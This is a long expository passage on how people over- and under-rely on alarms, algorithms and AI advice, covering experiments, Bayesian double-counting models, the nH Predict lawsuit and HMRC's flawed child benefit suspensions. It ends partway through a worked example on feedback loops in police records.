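People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment that interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true.

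Matching the response rate to the precision is a poor policy, though it sounds sensible. In the earlier example, a system flags 575 patients, 80 of whom have sepsis. Nurses who answered a random 14% of those flags would check about 80 patients, find only 11 of the 80 with sepsis, and miss the other 69. By the action thresholds worked out earlier, they should check every flagged patient and give none of them the drastic treatment without more evidence.

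False alarms may also lead to deaths outside hospitals. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The comparison is observational, so places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but Simmons and Sutter tried to account for storm strength and the people in the storms' path.

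Air traffic controllers seem to be an exception. Their systems sound an alert when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* and judged 45% of them false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts overall, but showed no sign of ignoring the true ones or answering them more slowly. They had often already spotted the conflict on their own screens and begun to redirect the aircraft. They could tolerate many false alerts because they had another way to tell which alerts were true.

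### Rejecting an algorithm after a mistake

People can also reject advice that is better than their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. One task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Some participants first saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out. They were less willing to bet on it than participants who had seen nothing, even though the model had made smaller errors than the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

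This differs from the cry-wolf effect. A nurse who ignores alarms has correctly learned that most are false, but has drawn too strong a conclusion. Dietvorst's participants had seen evidence that the model was the better forecaster, but they seem to have compared it with perfection instead of the alternative. Someone who dismisses a recommender because it is usually wrong, without asking how often random picks would be right, makes the same mistake.

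### When bad advice is worse than none

Because people follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice, an imperfect aid can do more harm than good. The most quoted estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007). Wickens and Dixon pooled some twenty studies of people using automated aids to detect or diagnose something, and plotted the benefit of each aid against its reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

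The 70% figure refers to reliability, which here means roughly the share of all judgements that the aid gets right. This is closer to accuracy than to precision. The system in the 10,000-patient example has a precision of 14% but is correct for about 95% of patients. An organisation that used 70% as a minimum precision for alerts would lose many that justify a quick check.

Even as a rule about accuracy, 70% does not travel well. The experiments described above supply a rough later test, because most of them measured people both with and without advice of known quality:

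| Task (adviser's record not disclosed) | Adviser right | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, no stakes | almost never | about 28% | 9% |
| Drone game, laboratory | 50% | 72% | about 63% |
| Drone game, online | 50% | 65% | about 53% |
| Lie detection, weakest adviser | 20% | about 31% | 26% |
| Lie detection, middling adviser | 40% | about 40% | 38% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | about 50% | 46% | about 51% |
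| Lie detection, best adviser | 60% | about 38% | 48% |

The drone figures are based on the assumption that accuracy did not change in the rounds where the robot agreed with the participant. In those rounds, participants almost always repeated their answer. The puzzle figure is an average of the results for right and wrong advice.

Two of these advisers helped, although none reached 70%. In every row, advice lowered accuracy when the adviser was clearly worse than the person and raised it when the adviser was better. The middling lie detector was about as accurate as the participants, and the small drop with its advice was not statistically significant. Advice that was 50% reliable helped people with hard puzzles but harmed people who could mostly remember a picture. This pattern would be expected if people follow advice part of the time and are not very good at spotting which advice is wrong,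 because their results are then a mixture of their own accuracy and the adviser's. A crossover near 70% may just reflect how well people did alone in the tasks that Wickens and Dixon reviewed.

An organisation could therefore compare the aid with its own staff, on its own cases, instead of looking for a universal minimum. An aid that is worse than the staff can still help if the staff can tell when it is right, as the air traffic controllers could. This is harder to tell when a chatbot explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

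### Do visible errors explain the difference?

A common explanation for the two patterns is that people respond to the errors they can see. A nurse who answers a false alarm sees within minutes that the patient is fine. A detective who acts on a false face match may not find out for months, and the players of the drone game never found out. On this account, people reject advice when they learn of its errors quickly, and trust it too much when they learn of them late or never.

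Several results fit the idea that people over-rely on bad advice when they haven't seen how often it is wrong. In the drone game, the film questions and the first puzzle experiment, participants got little or no feedback and relied too much on the advice. In the lie-detection experiment, people trusted the weak advisers less once they knew the advisers' record. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after watching it make mistakes, and doctors dismiss drug warnings that they have often seen to be irrelevant.

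Other results don't fit this pattern well. Feedback in the puzzle experiment made people reject more wrong answers but also follow slightly more right ones, so it made them more selective rather than more distrustful of the chatbot overall. The air traffic controllers saw many false alerts and kept responding to the true ones. In the film experiments, higher stakes reduced the use of a bad chatbot even without feedback. People also don't always trust an adviser whose errors are hidden. Lie-detection participants who knew nothing of the AI's record probably deferred to it in only about a third of disagreements. This estimate assumes that their guesses and the AI's were otherwise unrelated, and so would have differed on about two-thirds of the transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe an experiment in which von Schenk and others offered people a lie detector without telling them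 that it was right 67% of the time. Only a minority chose to use it, although those who did almost always followed it.

Effort may explain some of what visibility does not. Accepting a chatbot's answer saves work, while responding to an alarm creates it. Someone who always took the easier course would over-rely on chatbots and under-rely on alarms, even with the same information about both. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when corrections took extra effort, which fits this explanation. But effort can't explain everything, because changing an answer in the drone game took no less work than repeating it, and Dietvorst's participants could bet on either forecaster with equal ease. A clean test would keep the advice and the effort the same and vary only whether people learn the outcome. The puzzle experiment nearly did this,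 but it also changed the payment.

The same people can ignore a system's flags and still feel reassured when it doesn't flag a patient, partly because false alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. A false alarm is usually discovered when somebody checks, but a missed case is discovered only later, and often nobody connects it with the lack of an alarm. Nurses may therefore see most of the 495 false flags in the example and come to distrust the alert, while the 20 patients with sepsis whom it missed are scattered among 9,405 other patients without a flag.

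## Why weak advice gets too much weight

Hidden errors and saved effort partly explain how people respond to advice, but not why someone with good evidence of their own would set that evidence aside, or add a system's opinion to it as if that opinion contained new information. Researchers have proposed several causes. These can operate together, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### Assuming that the system is competent

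People who know nothing about an AI system's record often assume that it is good. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed other people as well as themselves.

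Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers told only half of them that the system was right about 76% of the time. At the end, the uninformed group guessed that it had been right 67% of the time, and the informed group guessed 68%. The two groups had also revised their estimates in much the same way, so participants gave advice of unknown accuracy about as much weight as advice they had been told was right about 76% of the time.

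This did little harm, because the system was better than either group thought. The same assumption does more harm when the adviser has a poor record. People expected the lie detector to be right 60% of the time, for example, but it was right 20% of the time. Some people still followed it after learning its record, so assumed competence can't be the only cause.

### Checking less once an answer is present

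People have less reason to look for an answer when one is already on the screen. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a system that writes out its reasoning and drafts a report for the radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. With its help, radiologists finished abnormal cases in about 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5. Some of the time saved must have been typing, since they still confirmed the findings, but working faster also leaves less time to notice something the draft omits.

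Other radiologists made worse judgements in some kinds of case when they saw an AI system's probabilities, even though they took about 4% longer per case (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). A probability is one more thing to consider, whereas a draft report replaces work. Participants in the face experiment seem to have spent more time on a photograph when the AI contradicted them. If people mostly relax when the advice agrees with them, they will miss the errors they share with the system.

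### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number one sees, even if that number is irrelevant. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A risk score could have a similar effect if a doctor sees it before forming a view.

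Anchoring on the system's figure can't explain the results of the face experiment, because the advice participants saw contained no number. Participants also committed to their own estimate first, which should have largely protected them if anchoring were the main problem, because that estimate would have been their anchor. Yet when people who had put the chance at 10% or less were told "More likely Over 21", their average estimate jumped from 2.5% to about 32%. Anchoring may still matter where staff see a score before anything else. Two anchors could also explain the pathologists' habit of settling near the midpoint between their own figure and the AI's, but so could sensible averaging.

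### Reading fluency as confidence

Readers may take a clear, well-organised explanation as a sign that its conclusion is sound, because it is easy to follow. The radiologists who read the AI's full reasoning about chest X-rays mostly agreed that it made them more confident in their decisions. They also mostly agreed that it had not biased them, although people are poor judges of their own bias. Their ratings can't show whether the extra confidence was deserved, but it may have been, because they were experts whose first conclusions often matched the AI's.

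Fluency is a more plausible reason for people to give weak advice too much weight when the advice comes from a chatbot than when it is a bare alert or score. In the face experiment, advice of three or four words still influenced people who had been almost certain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test comes back positive, and a positive result is four times as likely in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. An AI system that uses the same blood test then flags the patient. If the doctor treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength, the doctor's estimate rises to 16 to 9, or 64%.

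Counting one blood test twice raised the doctor's estimate from 31% to 64%, with no new information about the patient. The drastic treatment in the earlier example required at least a 33% chance, so the doctor would now give it. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on what one already knows.

People easily give an AI's agreement too much weight because agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag a patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. But if the AI merely repeats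 the doctor's evidence, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. The doctor sees two flags in either case, and has to know where the AI's information came from to tell which figure applies.

### How overlap turns help into harm

Amin and colleagues built a model of when such advice helps. Its central result is an equation:

benefit of advice = value of the information it adds − loss from misusing it

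The first term is the most that a perfect reasoner could gain from the advice, given what they already know. The second is the gap between that reasoner's decisions and the real person's. The second term is zero for a perfect reasoner, so advice can never hurt them. When the second term is larger than the first, a real person does worse with advice than without it.

The model represents knowledge as a collection of clues. The doctor and the AI system each have some of them. *Information overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. If the AI uses three clues and the doctor knows two of them, the overlap is two-thirds. The AI reports only an average of its clues, and the doctor combines that average with her own estimate as though they had no clues in common.

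Suppose the doctor has ten clues, and her general knowledge of such patients is worth another ten. If the AI has *a* clues and the overlap is λ, her average squared error is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = 20 + a

She believes that her error is 1/T, which would be true if every clue were separate. The other term is the price of the overlap. The table sets her error without advice at 100, so lower numbers are better:

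| Overlap | AI's clues (already known to the doctor) | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (one-third) | 3 (1) | 154 | 95 |
| | 12 (4) | 91 | 78 |
| | 24 (8) | 59 | 62 |
| Intermediate (two-thirds) | 3 (2) | 154 | 102 |
| | 9 (6) | 105 | 98 |
| | 12 (8) | 91 | 94 |
| High (five-sixths) | 6 (5) | 125 | 107 |
| | 12 (10) | 91 | 102 |

When the overlap between the AI's information and the doctor's is below one-half, most of what the AI contributes is new, so even a weak system helps a doctor who counts the shared information twice. As the system improves, it eventually does better alone than she does with its help, because double-counting leads her to misuse good advice.

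With intermediate overlap, a weak but informative system makes her decisions worse. The three-clue system has one clue that she lacks. A perfect reasoner would use it to reduce the error from 100 to 98, but her error rises to 102. In the equation, the advice adds 2 and she loses 4 by misusing it. With this overlap, the system helps her only if it has at least seven clues. A hospital that tested the AI by itself would find that it did better than guessing, and might wrongly conclude that showing it to doctors could do no harm.

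When the overlap is high (above three-quarters with these numbers), pairing the doctor with the AI is never the best choice. The hospital should rely only on whichever of the two is stronger.

The doctor's error rises only from 100 to 102, but she believes the three-clue system has reduced it to 87. This makes her much surer of her estimate, which matters when a decision depends on whether a probability has passed an action threshold.

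The central equation holds for several common measures of error, but the limits on overlap depend on stronger assumptions. The assumptions are that the quantity the doctor estimates follows a bell curve, that the clues are independent and about equally informative, and that the AI reports a number. The doctor is also assumed to know exactly how accurate she and the AI are, to make no mistake except double-counting, and never to learn from experience. A hospital could not apply "one-half" as a rule to its sepsis alerts, because a sepsis alert is a yes or a no and many of its users don't know its record. Someone who overrated a weak system would probably do worse than this doctor, and someone who gave it less weight would probably do better.

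Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays about the same as a system improves, as long as it uses the same kind of information. A better model trained on the same medical records would repeat as much of what the doctor already knows as the old one did, while a new sensor might repeat less. They offer no data on this, or on how large the overlap is in any real workplace.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

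Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence that professionals double-count. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI system, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each condition. The researchers always showed radiologists the X-ray and varied whether they also showed them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

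The researchers used three designs:

| Radiologists | What each one did |
|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four conditions |
| 33 | Read 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it |

The correct answer for each case was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

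Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' assessments when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent. More information should not worsen the judgment of someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the error in how the radiologists combined the two.

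In the best-fitting model, radiologists made two errors. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that would be correct if it were independent (0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own evidence).

People can give advice too little weight and still be misled by it if they wrongly treat it as independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow estimates a 30% chance of it. The AI analyses the same image and also estimates 30%. If both estimates are based on the shadow, the combined estimate should stay near 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source compares its 30% with the 10% base rate and takes it as further evidence of disease. Giving that evidence full weight would raise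 the radiologist's estimate to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, it rises to about 40%, which is still too high.

The adjustment can even go in the wrong direction. If the radiologist had started at 40%, the AI's 30% might be a reason to lower the estimate, because the system gave the same shadow a lower probability of disease. But 30% is still above the base rate, so the radiologist treats it as evidence of disease and raises the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues identified the 22.5% of readings in which double-counting should have this effect. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 4 percentage points. In the 25% of readings where the theory predicted a clear improvement, the error fell by 9.5 points. The double-counting model reproduced the increase in error, which a model in which radiologists merely underweighted the AI could not, though it predicted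 smaller effects than the experiment found.

Another possible explanation, that fear of liability might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate after a worrying prediction but afraid to lower one, does not fit the cases in which the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Radiologists lowered their estimates in those cases and did better. A more serious limitation is that the researchers could not observe what each radiologist saw in the image and had to infer it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without AI.

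The experiments also don't test the limits in Amin and colleagues' model, because nobody measured the overlap and this AI was stronger than most of its users. The experiments do show that experts double-count even after training that included the system's record and fifty worked examples. In an interview with Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on what people aren't already looking at, so that the advice would be closer to the independent evidence people assume it is.

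### When agreement changes nothing

In the face experiment, once participants were more than about 62% sure that a person was over 21, hearing "More likely Over 21" had no detectable effect on their average estimate. This complicates the double-counting account, because people who double-count should become surer when advice agrees with them. Someone who was 70% sure and treated the AI's agreement as independent evidence should have moved to about 86%.

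Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described people's average responses to AI advice better than the kind of model Agarwal and colleagues used. Under this rule, people ignore advice that agrees with them, and when the AI disagrees, they move a little more than halfway from their own estimate towards 50%. Someone who starts at 2.5% ends near 29%. A person who knew the AI's record and treated its advice as independent would have gone only to about 7%.

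The form of the advice may explain the difference. A person who already thinks someone is over 21 learns nothing new from the label "More likely Over 21", whereas people can compare a probability from an X-ray system with their own estimate and with the base rate. But the random robot in the drone game also gave only a yes or a no, and its agreement raised people's confidence by 16 points. Double-counting is well supported for experts who read probabilities, but less certain for people who see only a yes or a no.

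### When it is reasonable to defer

Following advice without checking it can be sensible if the adviser is usually better and checking takes a lot of effort. Participants in the face experiment were right about 62% of the faces on their own, compared with 76% for the AI. After seeing its advice they reached 66%, and nine in ten would have done better by copying it every time. Many had also started out far too sure of themselves, so their large revisions look less foolish than the calculation above suggests. Moehring told Krass that people checking facts in another experiment sometimes overrode the AI when its confidence was 95%, mainly because they overrated their own information.

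Agarwal and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's reading at about $10. If missing a diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases of one common condition, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Deference then means choosing which cases to leave to the AI, and it works best where the AI has a good record and its confidence is high.

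A low-precision flag rarely meets those conditions. The system in the 10,000-patient example is highly accurate overall, but most of its flags are wrong, so a doctor who accepts one as a diagnosis will usually be mistaken. A nurse who defers to the system on whom to check is using it for a task it does fourteen times better than chance. Checking is also inexpensive compared with the harm it prevents. In the earlier comparison, treating every flagged patient without a second test did far more damage than the test would have cost.

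People who defer to the AI also fail to use what only they know, such as the clinical history that helped the radiologists. An employee who follows a flag for fear of blame may be acting reasonably in their own interest, but that doesn't make the flag any more likely to be right.

Even complete deference to the AI would not justify the doctor's 64%. Deferring to an adviser means adopting the adviser's probability in place of one's own. If the AI started from the same 10% and used the same blood test, its probability was 31%, so a doctor who trusted it entirely would have stayed at 31%.

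## How organisations turn advice into decisions

The doctor who counted one blood test twice misjudged the probability of sepsis. A caseworker, by contrast, may know that a flag is probably wrong and still follow it, because her employer will blame her for ignoring a correct flag but not for following a wrong one. Telling her how accurate the system is will not change her decision if she already knows.

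### The price of disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this situation with two people. One designs the system and decides when it will recommend a safe action and when a risky one. The other sees the recommendation, has some information that the system lacks, and makes the choice. In their main example, the second person is a judge who can jail a defendant (the safe action) or release him (the risky one).

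Both people want to avoid jailing someone harmless and releasing someone dangerous. But the judge has an extra worry. If he releases a defendant whom the system recommended jailing, and the defendant commits a crime, the judge will be in more trouble than if there had been no recommendation.

Let c₁ be the harm of playing safe when there was no danger, and c₂ the harm of taking the risk when there was. Without the extra worry, the judge should jail the defendant when the probability of danger is above the usual action threshold, here c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Now let Δ be the judge's personal cost of having released a dangerous defendant against advice. When the system recommends jail, the judge's threshold falls to

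c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose an officer in a benefits office has to decide whether to stop a flagged family's payments. Stopping them does 6 units of harm if the family is eligible, and continuing them costs the public 4 units if it is not. The officer should therefore stop the payments when the chance that the family is ineligible is above 6/10, or 60%. But if she clears a flagged family that turns out to be ineligible, she will also face an audit, which she dreads as much as a loss of 10 units. Her threshold falls to 6/20, or 30%. The table shows the average loss from each choice, where the chance of ineligibility already takes the flag into account:

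| Chance that the family is ineligible | Loss from stopping payments | Public's loss from continuing | Officer's loss from continuing | Best for the public | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | Continue | Continue |
| 40% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 | Continue | Stop |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 9.8 | Stop | Stop |

In the middle row, the officer stops the payments even though she believes the flag is more likely wrong than right. Across 100 such families, her choice does 360 units of harm to the 60 that are eligible. Continuing to pay all 100 would have done 160 units of harm to the public.

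McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why decision-makers might be worse off for disagreeing with a recommendation. One is institutional. A doctor whose patient comes to harm may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the applicant's scores were good. The opposite mistake, being too cautious, often goes unnoticed because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released or how a rejected applicant would have worked.

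The other reason is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure both from what would have happened if they had followed the advice. If a mistake made against advice feels twice as bad as the same mistake made without advice, Δ is 4 in the example and the threshold is 6/14, or 43%. An officer who faces no audit would then clear the family in the middle row but would still stop payments to a family with a 50% chance of being ineligible.

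In the model, raising the penalty never makes people follow the advice less and never reduces the organisation's losses. The effect is largest in difficult cases, because an officer who is certain of the answer has no reason to fear a mistake. If the penalty is large and the system has much less information than the officer, the organisation can do worse with recommendations than without them. Amin and colleagues found that advice could never hurt a perfect reasoner. McLaughlin and Spiess's officer also reasons perfectly, but advice can still do harm because she weighs her own losses as well as the public's.

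The officer will follow the advice even more often if she is penalised for every departure from it, whether or not the departure was a mistake. With a flat penalty of d, her threshold is (6 − d)/10. A penalty of 3 lowers it to 30%, and with any penalty above 6 she will stop payments even to families she knows are eligible. A staff target imposes this kind of penalty if it counts departures from a prediction without regard to who was right.

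This theory doesn't show how large the penalty is in any real office. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Alex Albright in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions, which at least fits the theory. They mainly propose giving the more distorting recommendation less often and withholding advice when the system's prediction is uncertain.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

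Many older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. After a patient leaves hospital, the plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. UnitedHealth, a large insurer, manages these stays through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020 and later renamed. One of naviHealth's tools, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay.

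UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning tool. Its lawyers write in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, that the tool uses past experience to estimate how long a patient will stay, what function they may regain and what help they will need afterwards. Staff who expect a discharge on a certain date can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care. If a coordinator can't determine that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, and only these doctors can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

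The lawyers also state that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the patient to a doctor. So even by the company's account, the tool affects when ending coverage is considered. A doctor who never sees the estimate may be judging a case that arrived that day because of it. The doctor's decision may still be right, but knowing who signed a denial is not enough to tell how much the tool influenced it.

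In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news publication, reported stronger pressure at naviHealth, where managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the length nH Predict estimated and had later tightened the target to 1%. For a stay of twenty days, 1% is about five hours. Patients with similar records recover at different speeds, so no tool could predict individual needs that closely. Even if the target applied to a coordinator's average, the coordinator would have to offset every patient who needed longer than predicted with others who left early. The target resembles the flat cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because extra days count against the coordinator whether or not the patient needed them.

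Families of two patients who had died sued that same month. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), they alleged that an AI program was used to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. Their complaint alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

Both figures are unproven claims, and even if true they do not give an error rate. With 10,000 denials, a 0.2% appeal rate and a 90% success rate would mean 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. The total number of wrong denials could be anything from 18 to 9,998. The appealed denials may not represent the rest, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and very ill patients may be less able to.

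The burden of challenging a denial falls on the patient. UnitedHealth's lawyers say that under federal rules, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending but gets the detailed explanation only after appealing. The alleged errors became known largely through such appeals and former employees who spoke to reporters.

The lawsuit is still undecided. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two claims about the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over at least some documents in six of the seven categories the families requested, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage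 denial case* in Becker's. HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) stresses that this order did not settle the merits.

The families also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. The court has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

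No court has found that nH Predict replaced doctors, or that any particular share of denials was wrong. This lawsuit may never establish that share, because the remaining claims concern who made the decisions, not whether patients needed more care.

### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some don't tell HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants after comparing its records with travel data from the Home Office. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated, and most of what follows comes from its report, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

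HMRC used data matching, not machine learning. The Home Office compared two sets of records and returned the names of claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for at least twelve weeks. HMRC told the auditors that it made no automated decisions and that its staff suspended each claim manually.

The travel data had known gaps. The data recorded planned journeys, including trips that people later cancelled, and covered only flights. A parent who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did people who flew from Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin and across the land border. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes another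 that spent five days in Vienna in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a flagged claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 13% of the matches they investigated. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. It took this figure as support for suspending payments immediately.

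The process changed before the full launch in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end. The search for absences also expanded to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. The pilot's 61% therefore came from a process that HMRC was no longer using.

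| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Found eligible or cleared by payroll records | 46% | 59% |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

The table gives the pilot's share of ineligible claimants as 54% instead of 61% because it also counts people whom the payroll check removed before HMRC contacted them. In the rollout, about six in ten flags were wrong. The National Audit Office's summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, puts the number of genuine claimants who lost payments at over 8,000. This appears to exclude 5,327 people whom the late payroll check cleared after HMRC had stopped their payments. Including them brings the total to 14,156.

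HMRC found only 2,245 ineligible claimants among the pilot's 200,000, or about 1.1%, so the flag was still much better than chance. It was a good reason to check payroll records, but a weak reason to stop a family's income before checking them.

Moving the payroll check also changed what the staff could contribute. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the person knows something that the system does not, and the penalty stops them from using it. HMRC's temporary staff had little such knowledge. An officer who sees only a travel record has no good reason to reject it, even if she faces no penalty for disagreeing.

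HMRC stopped a family's payments without having to show that they had emigrated, then gave the claimant a month to prove that they lived in the UK. Most had to supply tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor. Travellers to most other European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. People who did not reply lost the benefit. The Conservative MP Andrew Snowden complained that families had been "forced to prove their innocence", according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

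The precision HMRC measured for the flags also depends on the burden of proof. Some of those who never replied may have been eligible, which would make the 38% too high. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, and the auditors think this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 59% may therefore have been ineligible.

HMRC's own measures were slow to reveal the problem. It tracked how many claims were wrong and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure or target for how claimants were treated. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased and journalists and MPs took up their cases. By the end of the month, it had stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check.

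Early results made the flags look less accurate than they were. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reported that HMRC had found only 1,019 of the claims, or 4.3%, to be fraudulent, and that 7,781 cases were still open. The final share of ineligible claims was almost nine times as high. HMRC had cleared most eligible families by mid-November but did not confirm most ineligible claims until January and February.

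HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it ran the payroll check first and gave claimants a month to reply before stopping any payments.

### What the records show afterwards

HMRC knows the outcome for nearly all the flagged families, but not how many of the others had moved abroad. A family that left by ferry would not have appeared in the flight data. Even in the pilot, which began with a random sample, HMRC investigated only the claimants the travel data had flagged. It can therefore estimate the precision of its flags but not their recall.

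Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check whether a flag was right. A judge who jails a defendant will never learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. Predicted lengths of stay can also appear accurate because insurers act on them. If an insurer ends coverage on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the recorded stay matches the prediction. If staff met a target of keeping every stay within 1% of its predicted length, the predictions would appear accurate to within 1%, whether or not the patients were ready to leave. A new model trained on those records would predict stays of the same length for similar patients, even if they needed more time. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict, but records of actual stays could not rule it out.

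Suppose, for example, that police patrol two districts, North and South, which have the same amount of crime, and that a patrol in either one finds an incident 10% of the time. Records show 60 incidents in North and 40 in South, but only because police used to patrol North more. The police now use these records to assign 100 patrols a week.

If an organisation divides 100 patrols between two districts in proportion to their recorded incidents, 60 go to North and find 6 incidents, and 40 go to South and find 4. If it sends all 100 to the district with more recorded incidents, they go to North and find 10.

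| After ten weeks | Incidents recorded in North | Incidents recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
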